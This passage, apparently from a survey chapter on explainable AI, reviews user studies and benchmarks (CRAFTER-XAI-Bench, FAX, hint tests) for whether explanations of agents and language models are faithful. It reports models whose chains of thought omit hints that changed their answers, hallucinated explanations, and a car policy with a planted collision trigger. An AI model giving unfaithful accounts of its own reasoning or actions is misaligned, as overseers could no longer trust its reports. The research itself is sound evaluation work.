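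The reference answer is also flawed, because it records the reward used in training, not what the policy learned. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. If an agent trained to survive keeps running into ghosts, a faithful explanation may lead a careful reader to answer "lose a life", which would be scored as wrong. Synthetic data sets for classifiers have the same problem when a network fails to learn the planted rule.

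### Confidence and self-rated understanding

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, from very unconfident to very confident. After each set of four questions, they rated how well the explanations helped them understand the agent's goal. These latter ratings are reported here on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Answers given with confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Understanding |
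|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The second column combines "confident" and "very confident". More than half of the answers based on next-action descriptions were in these two categories, but those confident answers were right barely more often than guesses. With the videos, people were more accurate when they were more confident.

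With next-action descriptions, accuracy from the lowest confidence level to the highest was 55.6, 28.6, 28.7, 29.7 and 20.8 per cent. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but the first figure comes from only nine answers and the middle three are nearly equal. It is safer to conclude that confidence was almost no help in predicting accuracy for this method.

People's ratings of their own understanding were an equally poor guide to their accuracy. The videos and the next-action descriptions got nearly the same rating, although accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. The expected rewards ranked second in accuracy but last in ratings of understanding, confidence and ease of use. People may have mistaken understanding a simple sentence, such as "the agent will move left", for understanding the agent's goal.

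Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants' ratings and their accuracy within any method. But four questions give only a rough measure of one person's accuracy, so the study could have missed a modest correlation. Some participants also said the survey or the explanations confused them. If the researchers repeated the study, they would ask more questions per method and add attention checks.

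### Predicting attacks in a strategy game

People can describe an agent better without predicting its actions any better. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of the map's four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

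The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and the control group saw neither. Reward bars split an action value into the kinds of reward that make it up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c stands for a kind of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort. If the agent expects 100 points from destroying the fort and a loss of 30 from damage to an ally, the bars show 100 and −30 and the action value is 70.

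Participants predicted each attack before they saw what the agent did and the explanation for it, so an explanation could help only if they learned something from it that they could apply to later decisions. They apparently didn't, because accuracy didn't improve over the session in any group.

No group was consistently best either. At four decision points, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than chance. At three more, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. One control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations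 also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Part of this advantage may come from participants repeating what they saw on the screen. The researchers gave credit for saying that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who said so had seen the reward bars, which display expected points.

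Unlike the agent's play, the bars also showed large expected penalties for harming allies, even for attacks on enemies. The agent had learned these estimates while sometimes acting at random, so they included penalties for accidental attacks on allies. After training, however, it attacked an ally only when it had no alternative. Only eight participants noticed the exaggerated penalties, and all eight had seen reward bars. A test that counted only predicted attacks would not have measured this benefit of the bars.

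### Finding the cause of a failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) gave people a more practical task. A simulated robot gathers ingredients and makes coffee from an odd recipe that may include lava. The researchers removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to work out what had gone wrong.

The robot has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network to run this prediction backwards. Given the action the robot should have taken and the resulting state, this second network generates an image of what the robot would have had to see beforehand to choose that action.

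All 70 participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change to the environment | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
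| Non-essential object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Essential object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Essential object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the control group. Ratings and performance can therefore both improve when an explanation contains information people need for the task.

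It is less clear that this information had to come from the agent. Singh and colleagues trained each robot in an environment that never changed, so that it would fail when they altered something. The generated images may have helped mainly by showing participants the normal kitchen, which they could compare with the snapshots. Showing a third group an ordinary picture of the unaltered kitchen would help determine how much the world model added.

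In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) planted the fault in the agent. Their simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy meant to cause collisions. Because the researchers had programmed this trigger, they knew the right answer with certainty, which was not the case for the goals in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

Eight graduate students searched for the trigger with ASQ-IT, a system that finds clips matching a description, such as "starts in lane 2". Five others watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave the exact trigger as their final answer. The groups are too small to establish a difference in success, but the interviews suggest why searching might help. ASQ-IT users could look for clips that would prove them wrong. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users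 rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general answer, and participants in that group complained that they could not choose which clips they saw.

### Explanations that people like

Many studies ask people which explanation they prefer instead of asking them to identify the agent's goal. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, did this for written explanations of simulated rescue workers' actions. They trained a decision tree to imitate each policy, gave a language model the branch of the tree that applied to the current state, and asked it to explain the action. For comparison, they generated explanations from a sample of the agent's states and actions instead of the tree.

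Forty participants gave 1,106 answers about which of two explanations was more helpful. They significantly preferred explanations based on the tree to those based on sampled states and actions. Half of the latter contained hallucinations (invented facts or faulty reasoning), but participants' preferences did not differ significantly between explanations with and without hallucinations.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed the hallucinations, or may have noticed them and still found the explanations helpful. The study doesn't show which is right, but either way, preference is a poor test of faithfulness. The study could also have missed a small effect on preference, and participants could see what the agent did next, which gave them some way to check the explanations.

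An explanation can satisfy people even if it has no content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a chess assistant recommended moves and gave some people empty ("placebic") explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". It told others that the same move "forks the king and rook with your pawn", information they could use in later puzzles.

The same researchers ran a larger experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), about the best age to claim an American state pension. They gave each of 189 people informative explanations, empty ones or none during practice, then tested everyone without help. People who had received informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves to match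 a pension calculator, so the experiment did not test explanations of trained agents. It does show that measuring satisfaction can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one.

### Measuring what people can do

The Ms. Pac-Man study applied a proposal from Gyevnar and Towers (2025) in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that ratings measure users' opinions rather than whether an explanation works for its purpose. Ratings may also depend on who takes part and how the researchers word the questions, which makes studies hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation.

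| Measure | Task | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict one or more actions | May be easy to guess and explain little about long-term behaviour |
| Goal | Choose the agent's goal from a list | Needs a trained agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Predict the agent's next intermediate aim | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Identify a change to the state that would change the action | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
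| Time | Answer any of the above while the researchers time it | Very noisy |

They also suggest scoring people and agents that work together, although a team may succeed without using the explanations.

Researchers can't use a task to test explanations that give away its answer, which rules out next-action prediction for methods that state the next action and goal identification for methods that state the goal. The choice of task also favours some methods, as it did in Ms. Pac-Man, where the two methods that look several steps ahead did best. A method that did badly there might do well if people were asked which object affected a particular turn.

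Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside these measures, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Comparing confidence with accuracy also shows when an explanation has misled people, which can leave them worse off than having no explanation. If the researchers in the Ms. Pac-Man study had recorded only accuracy, they would not have known that people were confident in their wrong answers.

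Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on human evaluation can favour persuasive explanations over transparent ones. This objection applies more to preference studies than to goal identification, where a persuasive explanation that suggests the wrong goal lowers the score.

### Separating the reader from the explanation

In all these tasks, people may succeed because they already know the game, or fail because they can't understand a faithful explanation. A control group without explanations shows how well people do from prior knowledge alone. If 80 per cent of people correctly predict an action with an explanation and 78 per cent do so without one, the explanation accounts for at most two percentage points.

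Gyevnar and Towers recommend a comparison group without explanations and suggest that it could receive a plain description of the agent's next action. The Ms. Pac-Man study had no group without explanations, but its next-action descriptions can serve as this baseline. Results were about six percentage points higher with expected rewards than with these descriptions, and no higher with SARFA's maps. Shymanski and colleagues consider a group without explanations insufficient, because people may respond well to any explanation. Adding a group that receives empty explanations separates the effect of the content from the effect of receiving some text.

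The researchers can't use either control to distinguish an unreadable explanation from an unfaithful one, since people may learn nothing from either kind of explanation. To do that, they need a group that receives an explanation they know to be correct, in the same format. For example, they could program a car to brake whenever another car is within 20 metres and draw saliency maps that correctly highlight the nearest car. If people still can't predict when the car will brake, the problem is the format. If they can predict it from these maps but not from the maps an explainer produces for the same car, the explainer's maps are probably wrong or incomplete.

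Good performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model acting as the reader predicted most moves of an agent that followed a fixed route but never identified why the agent made them. A person could also predict moves from a false explanation that happens to suggest the right action, so researchers still need to check the explanation by changing the policy's input.

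## Checking written explanations against policies in CRAFTER-XAI-Bench

CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, published in May 2026, automates this kind of check for explanations written in ordinary language. A language model reads an explanation of a game-playing policy and predicts what the policy would do in slightly different situations if the explanation were right. The software then sets up those situations and runs the policy. Kim, Mun and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, together with FAX, a method that tests its own draft explanations with similar experiments before showing them to a user.

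### Three policies in an open world

The game is Crafter, a two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters while gathering materials and making tools. It has 17 possible actions and sees only an area nine squares wide and seven high. Many materials require tools made from simpler materials. To get a diamond, for example, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect. The game generates a new world for every episode (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*), so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route, as it might in Amidar.

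Kim and colleagues trained three deep Q-networks with different rewards and called them diamond, hoarder and pacifist. All three follow the same game rules, so general knowledge of Crafter is not enough to explain any one of them. In one example, two of the policies take the same action in the same state for different reasons.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each consisting of a policy, a game state and a question.

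| Kind of question | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 | What is the model's immediate plan? |
| Why | 10 | Why does the model collect wood? |
| What if | 11 | Does the model change its action if its inventory is empty? |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When will the model sleep? |

An explainer that relies on how people usually play might get some questions wrong. In three of the six scenarios with a question about when the policy attacks a monster, the policy is the pacifist. The explainer might answer "when a zombie comes close", which may be false for this policy.

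### From an explanation to five predictions

The evaluator, a language model called Qwen3-32B, receives the original state, the question and the explanation, picks out claims about the policy and turns them into five tests. Each test has a claim, a change to the state and the action the policy should take afterwards if the claim is true. The software can edit 104 features of the state, such as the material on a nearby square or the amount of wood the agent carries. It runs the policy on each edited state, and the faithfulness score is the share of predictions that match the policy's action.

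Suppose an agent is standing beside a table, facing a rock. It has wood, stone and a wooden pickaxe, and there is iron a few squares to the right. The agent makes a stone pickaxe, the tool for mining iron, and the explanation is that it did so to gather the iron. In fact, its policy is to make a stone pickaxe whenever it has the materials and doesn't already have one.

| Edit | Predicted action | Policy's action | Correct |
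|---|---|---|---|
| Move the iron from the right to the left | Make stone pickaxe | Make stone pickaxe | Yes |
| Replace the iron with grass | Mine the rock | Make stone pickaxe | No |
| Give the agent a stone pickaxe | Move right | Mine the rock | No |
| Take away the agent's stone | Mine the rock | Mine the rock | Yes |
| Put the iron right beside the agent | Make stone pickaxe | Make stone pickaxe | Yes |

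The explanation scores 3/5 = 0.6, although the reason it gives is false. Only the predictions about replacing the iron and giving the agent a pickaxe test whether the iron affects the policy's actions. The other predictions would come true whether or not it does.

The format also requires the evaluator to predict a single action, which is a problem when the iron is replaced. If the claim is true, the policy won't make the pickaxe, but the claim doesn't imply which of the other 16 actions it will take, so even a true claim can produce a wrong prediction. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) handles a similar problem in text generation by letting the reader predict a set of possible outputs, and counts the prediction as correct if the actual output is in the set. The set has to be much smaller than the full range of outputs, so "anything except making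 a pickaxe" would not qualify. For claims of this kind, a tester could instead remove the iron in many states and measure how much less often the policy makes a pickaxe.

Like XRL-Bench's scores, this score covers only one action at a time. Ten of the scenarios include questions about plans, and an answer such as "it will build a furnace and then look for diamonds" concerns hundreds of steps. Testing that answer properly would require letting the policy keep playing.

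### Precision and generality

The faithfulness score closely resembles precision, one of two measures that *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed for written explanations. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork. This is a reasonable statement about Morocco, but it misleads the reader about GPT-4. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and it said that it is not.

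To measure this, they had language models write several related questions for each explanation. Readers judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Questions for which it implied no answer were left out, and the rest are called simulatable. Then

precision = simulatable questions on which the model gives the implied answer / all simulatable questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions

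Precision measures how often the explanation leads to correct predictions, and generality measures how varied those predictions are. "It makes a stone pickaxe whenever it has the materials" and "It makes a stone pickaxe at this table when it is facing this rock" could both have perfect precision. But the first is much more informative because it can be used to predict what the imaginary policy will do in many different states, while the second applies only to near copies of the original state.

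Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures, with coefficients from −0.007 to 0.048, so testers need both. Precision was also nearly uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012). Noisy ratings can't account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions had a precision of 81 to 84 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

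CRAFTER-XAI-Bench doesn't measure how general an explanation is, so an explainer can score well with narrow claims if the evaluator builds five similar tests from them. The closest substitute is an informativeness rating from 1 to 5, based on how confident the language model thinks a user would feel about predicting the policy's behavior in new situations. The model is instructed to ignore whether those predictions would be accurate, so a sweeping false rule can score 5.

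Unlike in Chen and colleagues' procedure, the Crafter evaluator must always produce five predictions, even if the explanation implies fewer. "No, it would still move left" may be a complete and correct answer to a what-if question, but it supports only one prediction, so the evaluator has to guess the other four. The score therefore depends on both how accurate an explanation is and how much it covers. Kim and colleagues recognise this when they attribute one method's low faithfulness partly to its low informativeness.

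### How FAX checks a draft

FAX stands for Faithful Agentic XAI. In agentic XAI, a language model chooses which explanation tools to use, reads their output and writes an answer for the user. If a tool such as SHAP gives a misleading result, the language model may turn it into a fluent, convincing paragraph. It may also add reasons based on general knowledge of the game. FAX is designed to catch both kinds of error in four stages.

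1. Plan. The language model reads the question, the state and the policy's action, and then calls whichever tools it needs. They include SHAP, a summary of the episode, state editing and a search for counterfactuals.
2. Draft. It writes an answer from the results.
3. Verify. It splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three experiments for each. Before running an experiment, it writes down what the policy should do if the claim is true and what result would count against it.
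4. Rewrite. It keeps the claims that survived, revises or qualifies the doubtful ones and drops those the policy contradicted.

Only state editing and the counterfactual search are available for verification, because both report what the policy did. The statement "with the iron removed, the policy makes a pickaxe" is true exactly when running the policy on that state produces that action. A SHAP value is a calculation about the policy that a single run cannot confirm.

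In the pickaxe example, FAX could replace the iron with grass and test whether the policy still makes the pickaxe. If it does, FAX would drop the claim about gathering iron and might instead state that the policy makes a stone pickaxe when it has the materials, even with no iron in view. If the evaluator chose the same five edits as before, it would now correctly predict the result of removing the iron, and the score could rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

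Each experiment still gives evidence about only one edited state. Kim and colleagues warn that an edit may create an impossible state or change several meaningful things at once, in which case FAX should mark the result as inconclusive. They also caution against taking "verified" to mean that an explanation is correct in general. A successful counterfactual proves that one change alters the decision, but other causes may exist that FAX never tried.

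### What verification added

The table gives the average faithfulness scores in Crafter. ExplainerDashboard displays the output of standard explanation tools, and all the other explainers used Qwen3-32B to write their answers. The last column is a rough measure of cost. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, smaller evaluator | Tokens per question |
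|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerDashboard | 0.20 | 0.17 | not applicable |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 | 506 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5,958 |
| FAX without verification | 0.17 | 0.16 | 14,855 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 | 38,663 |

Giving a language model explanation tools and a structured procedure barely improved the faithfulness of its explanations, and most of the improvement came when verification was added. Fluency was close to the maximum for every method that used a language model, and FAX scored slightly higher without verification (0.99) than with it (0.97). Both versions scored 0.90 for informativeness. A user who judged these answers by how well they read would have no reason to prefer the verified ones.

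A score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were wrong. It is hard to say how many of these errors the explainer caused. The evaluator may have caused some of them, since it can misread a complicated state or, as with the missing iron, have to guess an action.

A language model might improve a draft just by rereading it, so Kim and colleagues added a control in which the model reflected on its draft and revised it without testing anything. They continued the same FAX runs in three ways and scored the results together.

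| Continuation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Verification and rewriting | 0.40 |
| Reflection and rewriting | 0.18 |
| Draft left as it was | 0.18 |

FAX scored 0.40 here instead of 0.46, but its lead over reflection was still 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. It did better than reflection in 34 scenarios, worse in four and equally well in three. Reflection made no difference on average. This is strong evidence that the language model could not find the errors in its drafts by thinking about them and needed new information from the policy.

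The control leaves open why the new information helped. FAX ran up to three extra experiments for each claim, while the reflecting model ran none. The improvement may depend on testing the draft claim by claim, or any extra experiments might have worked as well. The researchers could test this by giving another version the same number of state edits to use as it liked before writing its answer. If that version also scored about 0.40, splitting the draft into claims would be unnecessary.

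The confidence interval may also be too narrow. The 41 scenarios combine 10 questions with 14 game states, two of which appear to be consecutive steps in the same episode. Errors in scenarios that share a state are unlikely to be independent. Three policies are also a small sample of those someone might want to explain.

### Prior knowledge mistaken for faithfulness

Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on three tabular data sets, where the target models are classifiers that predict diabetes, reoffending by defendants (COMPAS) and credit risk (German credit). The language model without tools had the highest average score, 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX.

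A language model can do this well without learning anything about the particular classifier. Suppose it explains a diabetes prediction by saying that the patient's blood sugar is high. The evaluator lowers the blood sugar in the record and predicts that the answer will change to "no diabetes". Any reasonably accurate classifier is likely to agree, because high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes. The explanation then scores well as an account of the classifier, even though it draws only on medical knowledge. There are also only two possible outputs, so a guess would often be correct, whereas a random choice among Crafter's 17 actions would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

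The language model may even have memorised the data. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that language models had memorised many popular tabular data sets word for word, and that they made better predictions on data sets they had been trained on than on newer ones. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) lists versions of the diabetes and German credit data among the sets that language models have almost certainly been trained on. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Bordt and colleagues' study also did fairly well on new data, which the researchers put down largely to general knowledge of the world.

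To see how much prior knowledge affected the scores, Kim and colleagues removed from each data set the feature that best matched common assumptions about the subject. They then retrained the classifiers and repeated the test. An explainer that follows the classifier should adapt to the change, while one that relies on common assumptions should score worse.

| Data set | No tools, original | No tools, feature removed | FAX, original | FAX, feature removed |
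|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| German credit | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Average as printed | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

FAX's scores barely changed. The scores of the language model without tools changed a lot, falling from the best score to below chance on COMPAS but improving on diabetes. The retrained diabetes classifier may have relied on other features that also fit common medical knowledge. If so, removing one feature was not enough to stop the classifier from matching the language model's assumptions.

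The paper's figures for this test are inconsistent. In the text, the language model without tools averages 0.68 after the removal and scores 0.54 on COMPAS, but the detailed table in the appendix lists 0.60 and 0.44. The three scores in that table average 0.63, or 0.66 if 0.54 replaces 0.44, so neither printed average matches the printed scores. The text also describes FAX as tied with the language model that had free use of tools, but in the table FAX leads by 0.71 to 0.67. On any of these figures, the model without tools did worse on average than before the removal and worse than FAX. The size of the drop is uncertain, and most of it comes from COMPAS.

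A simpler test of the same suspicion would be to rename the classifier's inputs "feature 1", "feature 2" and so on. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* cites research in which performance fell to near chance after meaningful names and categories were removed. Because the classifier would be unchanged, a similar fall in an explainer's faithfulness score would mean that the score had depended on what the names suggested.

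Language models can still draw on prior knowledge when explaining Crafter policies. The game has been public since 2021, and a model can easily work out why a player might want a pickaxe. FAX's instructions include a warning that the policy has unknown goals of its own and that the model should not assume typical behaviour. The language model without tools scored 0.14, which suggests that general knowledge of the game is of limited help in this benchmark, although part of any explainer's score may still come from it.

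### Every explainer gets a different test

The evaluator derives its tests from the explanation, so two explainers of the same action face different tests. This makes sense for checking whether the claims in one explanation are true, but it is a weakness when comparing explainers, because a cautious one may get easier tests. For example, an explainer could say that the policy will keep making the pickaxe if a distant tree disappears, which is probably true but would be true of most policies.

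One solution is to fix the tests beforehand. In *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, the predictor studies questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predicts the model's answers to other questions without seeing their explanations. This design prevents an explanation from giving away the answer to its own test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes its test cases from existing data, on the grounds that artificial changes are ad hoc. A Crafter tester could do the same by choosing states from other episodes the policy had played. All the explainers would then be tested on the same states, and every state would be possible in the game.

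*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers two further corrections. The first is to subtract the predictor's score without the explanation, as in studies with human participants. In Crafter, the evaluator would predict the policy's action in each edited state once with the explanation and once without it. The scores for a language model without tools are not this baseline, because its explanations led to different edits.

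The second correction is for explanations that give away the answer. The tester splits the explanations into two groups by whether the predictor can get the answer from the explanation alone, averages the effect within each group, and then averages the two results. If the effect was 50 points for explanations that gave away the answer and 10 for the others, the final score would be 30, regardless of how many explanations were in each group.

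Giving away the answer is a particular concern with FAX, because its own verification and the benchmark's scoring both use state editing. During verification, FAX plans an edit, writes down the action it expects and runs the policy. The evaluator then does almost exactly the same thing with the same language model, which may well propose the same edits. An explanation that reports "with the iron removed, the policy still makes a pickaxe" therefore gives the evaluator both a test and its result.

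For the tabular data sets, Kim and colleagues give less weight to tests that repeat an edit word for word from the explanation. They state no such rule for Crafter, where FAX's lead is much larger. FAX deserves some credit for reporting true experimental results, since doing so is faithful. But a user wants to know what the policy will do in situations that FAX hasn't tried. Testing only edits that FAX hadn't already made would show how well its explanations carry over to new states.

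### A language model in place of a reader

Nobody checked whether people would make the same predictions from these explanations as Qwen3-32B did. The model may have predicted well from FAX's answers partly because it wrote them. When Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, FAX still came first, but its lead over ExplainerDashboard shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. The two evaluators agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since both belong to the same model family, they could also share errors of interpretation that a person or an unrelated model would not make.

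Chen and colleagues did make this comparison for their own test, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well (0.486) as people agreed with one another (0.504), but an older model, GPT-3, agreed with them less (0.339). A language model can therefore be an adequate substitute for human readers, but each model has to be checked on the task in question, and reading a Crafter map is quite different from answering general-knowledge questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which both human users and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after they see its explanation.

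Using human readers would not solve every problem either. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) studied written explanations of agents' policies and found that hallucinations generally did not correlate with how accurately people predicted the agent's actions. An invented detail can leave the prediction score unchanged if readers don't need it to predict the agent's next action.

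### Scoring an explanation against the wrong policy

CRAFTER-XAI-Bench is meant to test whether an explanation is specific to one policy. A tester could check this directly by running the five edits and predictions that the evaluator derived from an explanation of the diamond policy on the hoarder and pacifist policies as well. As with swapping policy graphs between Cart Pole agents, similar scores on all three policies would mean that the explanation mostly describes the game rather than the diamond policy.

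The policies will sometimes agree for good reasons, since any of them may need to drink when water is low. The most informative edits are those that lead the policies to take different actions, because no single predicted action can then be right for all of them.

Chen and colleagues used a similar control to check that their measure could detect bad explanations. They made a language model explain the answer it had not chosen, on questions it normally got right. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. A comparable fall in Crafter would be good evidence that the benchmark measures faithfulness to a particular policy. The experiment would take little work, because Kim and colleagues have released the three trained policies and all the explanations and scores.

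## Language-model agents explaining their own actions

In Crafter, a language model explained the actions of a separate policy. An agent built on a language model can also explain its own actions. For example, a programmer might ask such an agent to fix a bug. The agent might read files, edit code and run commands for an hour, then write a message describing what it did and why. The network generates this message one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the message is accurate, even though the same network chose the actions.

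### Before the action, after it and inside the network

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and models with extra training in producing it are called reasoning models. An agent may also explain a single answer afterwards, or describe a whole task in a final report. All of this text is different from the computation that produced the action, which is a long series of numerical operations inside the network, most of which never appear in words.

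A chain of thought becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the action it explains, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But it may still leave out the factor that determined the action.

A tester can check what an agent did by reading the log of commands kept by the software that runs it, but to check why, the tester has to change the situation and run the agent again. Suppose an agent tidying up a project deletes a folder named "old" and reports that it did so because it searched the code and found nothing that used the folder. The log shows whether the agent ran the search, but not whether the result was the reason for the deletion, because the agent might have deleted any folder with that name. To find out, the tester has to restore the project, add a file that uses the folder, and see whether the agent still deletes the folder.

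An agent's stated decision can also fail to follow from its written reasoning. The agents in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) carried out the decisions they stated, but failed to draw correct conclusions from their reasoning. A tester who compared only the stated decisions with the actions would miss this.

### Predicting the answers to altered questions

Chen and colleagues designed their precision score for models explaining their own answers. Readers use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions, and precision is the share of those predictions that are correct. The score resembles the faithfulness score in Crafter.

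Readers can disagree about whether an explanation implies an answer to another question. In one example, a model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some readers thought they could predict the answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because the explanation compared lifespans, while others thought they couldn't because it didn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told readers to predict an answer only if the explanation logically implied it, using common sense to fill in missing facts.

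Readers who use common sense to predict a model's answers can misjudge its explanation. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. Readers know that pigs are omnivores, so they predict that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks. If the model wrongly treats pigs as herbivores, it may answer no, and the explanation loses points even though the model followed it. Chen and colleagues accept this error because checking what the model knows for every question would take too long.

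They also compared reasoning written before the answer with explanations written after it. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | Model | Reasoning first | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | GPT-3.5 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | GPT-4 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

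Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise, since the answer follows from it, but they found no clear difference. Because precision was almost unrelated to plausibility, they conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise. This fits the earlier finding that readers did not significantly prefer explanations without hallucinations.

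*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* applies the test to news summaries and medical suggestions, where nobody could predict the exact wording of an output. The researchers break each explanation into points and measure how many of them appear in the output for a new input. For example, if the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Olympics should mention the ceremony.

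When people did the scoring, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The researchers argue that the low medical scores come from the models, not the test, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave the model its original explanation with instructions to follow it. That check shows that scorers can recognise a point when it is present, but not that the right points were extracted. The language model that extracted them made mistakes in 43 per cent of the medical explanations, compared with 4 per cent for summaries. Only 52 of the 90 altered medical questions were usable.

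The high scores for summaries are also hard to interpret without a control. Nearly any competent summary includes the key event, so a reader could have predicted that it would without seeing an explanation. Swapping two models' explanations would show how much the score depends on what is specific to each model.

A language model acting as the reader may answer the new question itself instead of predicting the other model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore includes a warning in the reader's instructions that predicting the correct answer will not work, because the model under study makes mistakes. The reader has to work out from the explanation what that model seems to understand.

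### Hints that change the answer

In a hint test, the tester plants a known influence and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

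If 40 answers switch and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the model scores 25 per cent. Many papers call this score the model's faithfulness.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they either arranged worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

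The 2025 Anthropic study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness.

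Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates from 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general.

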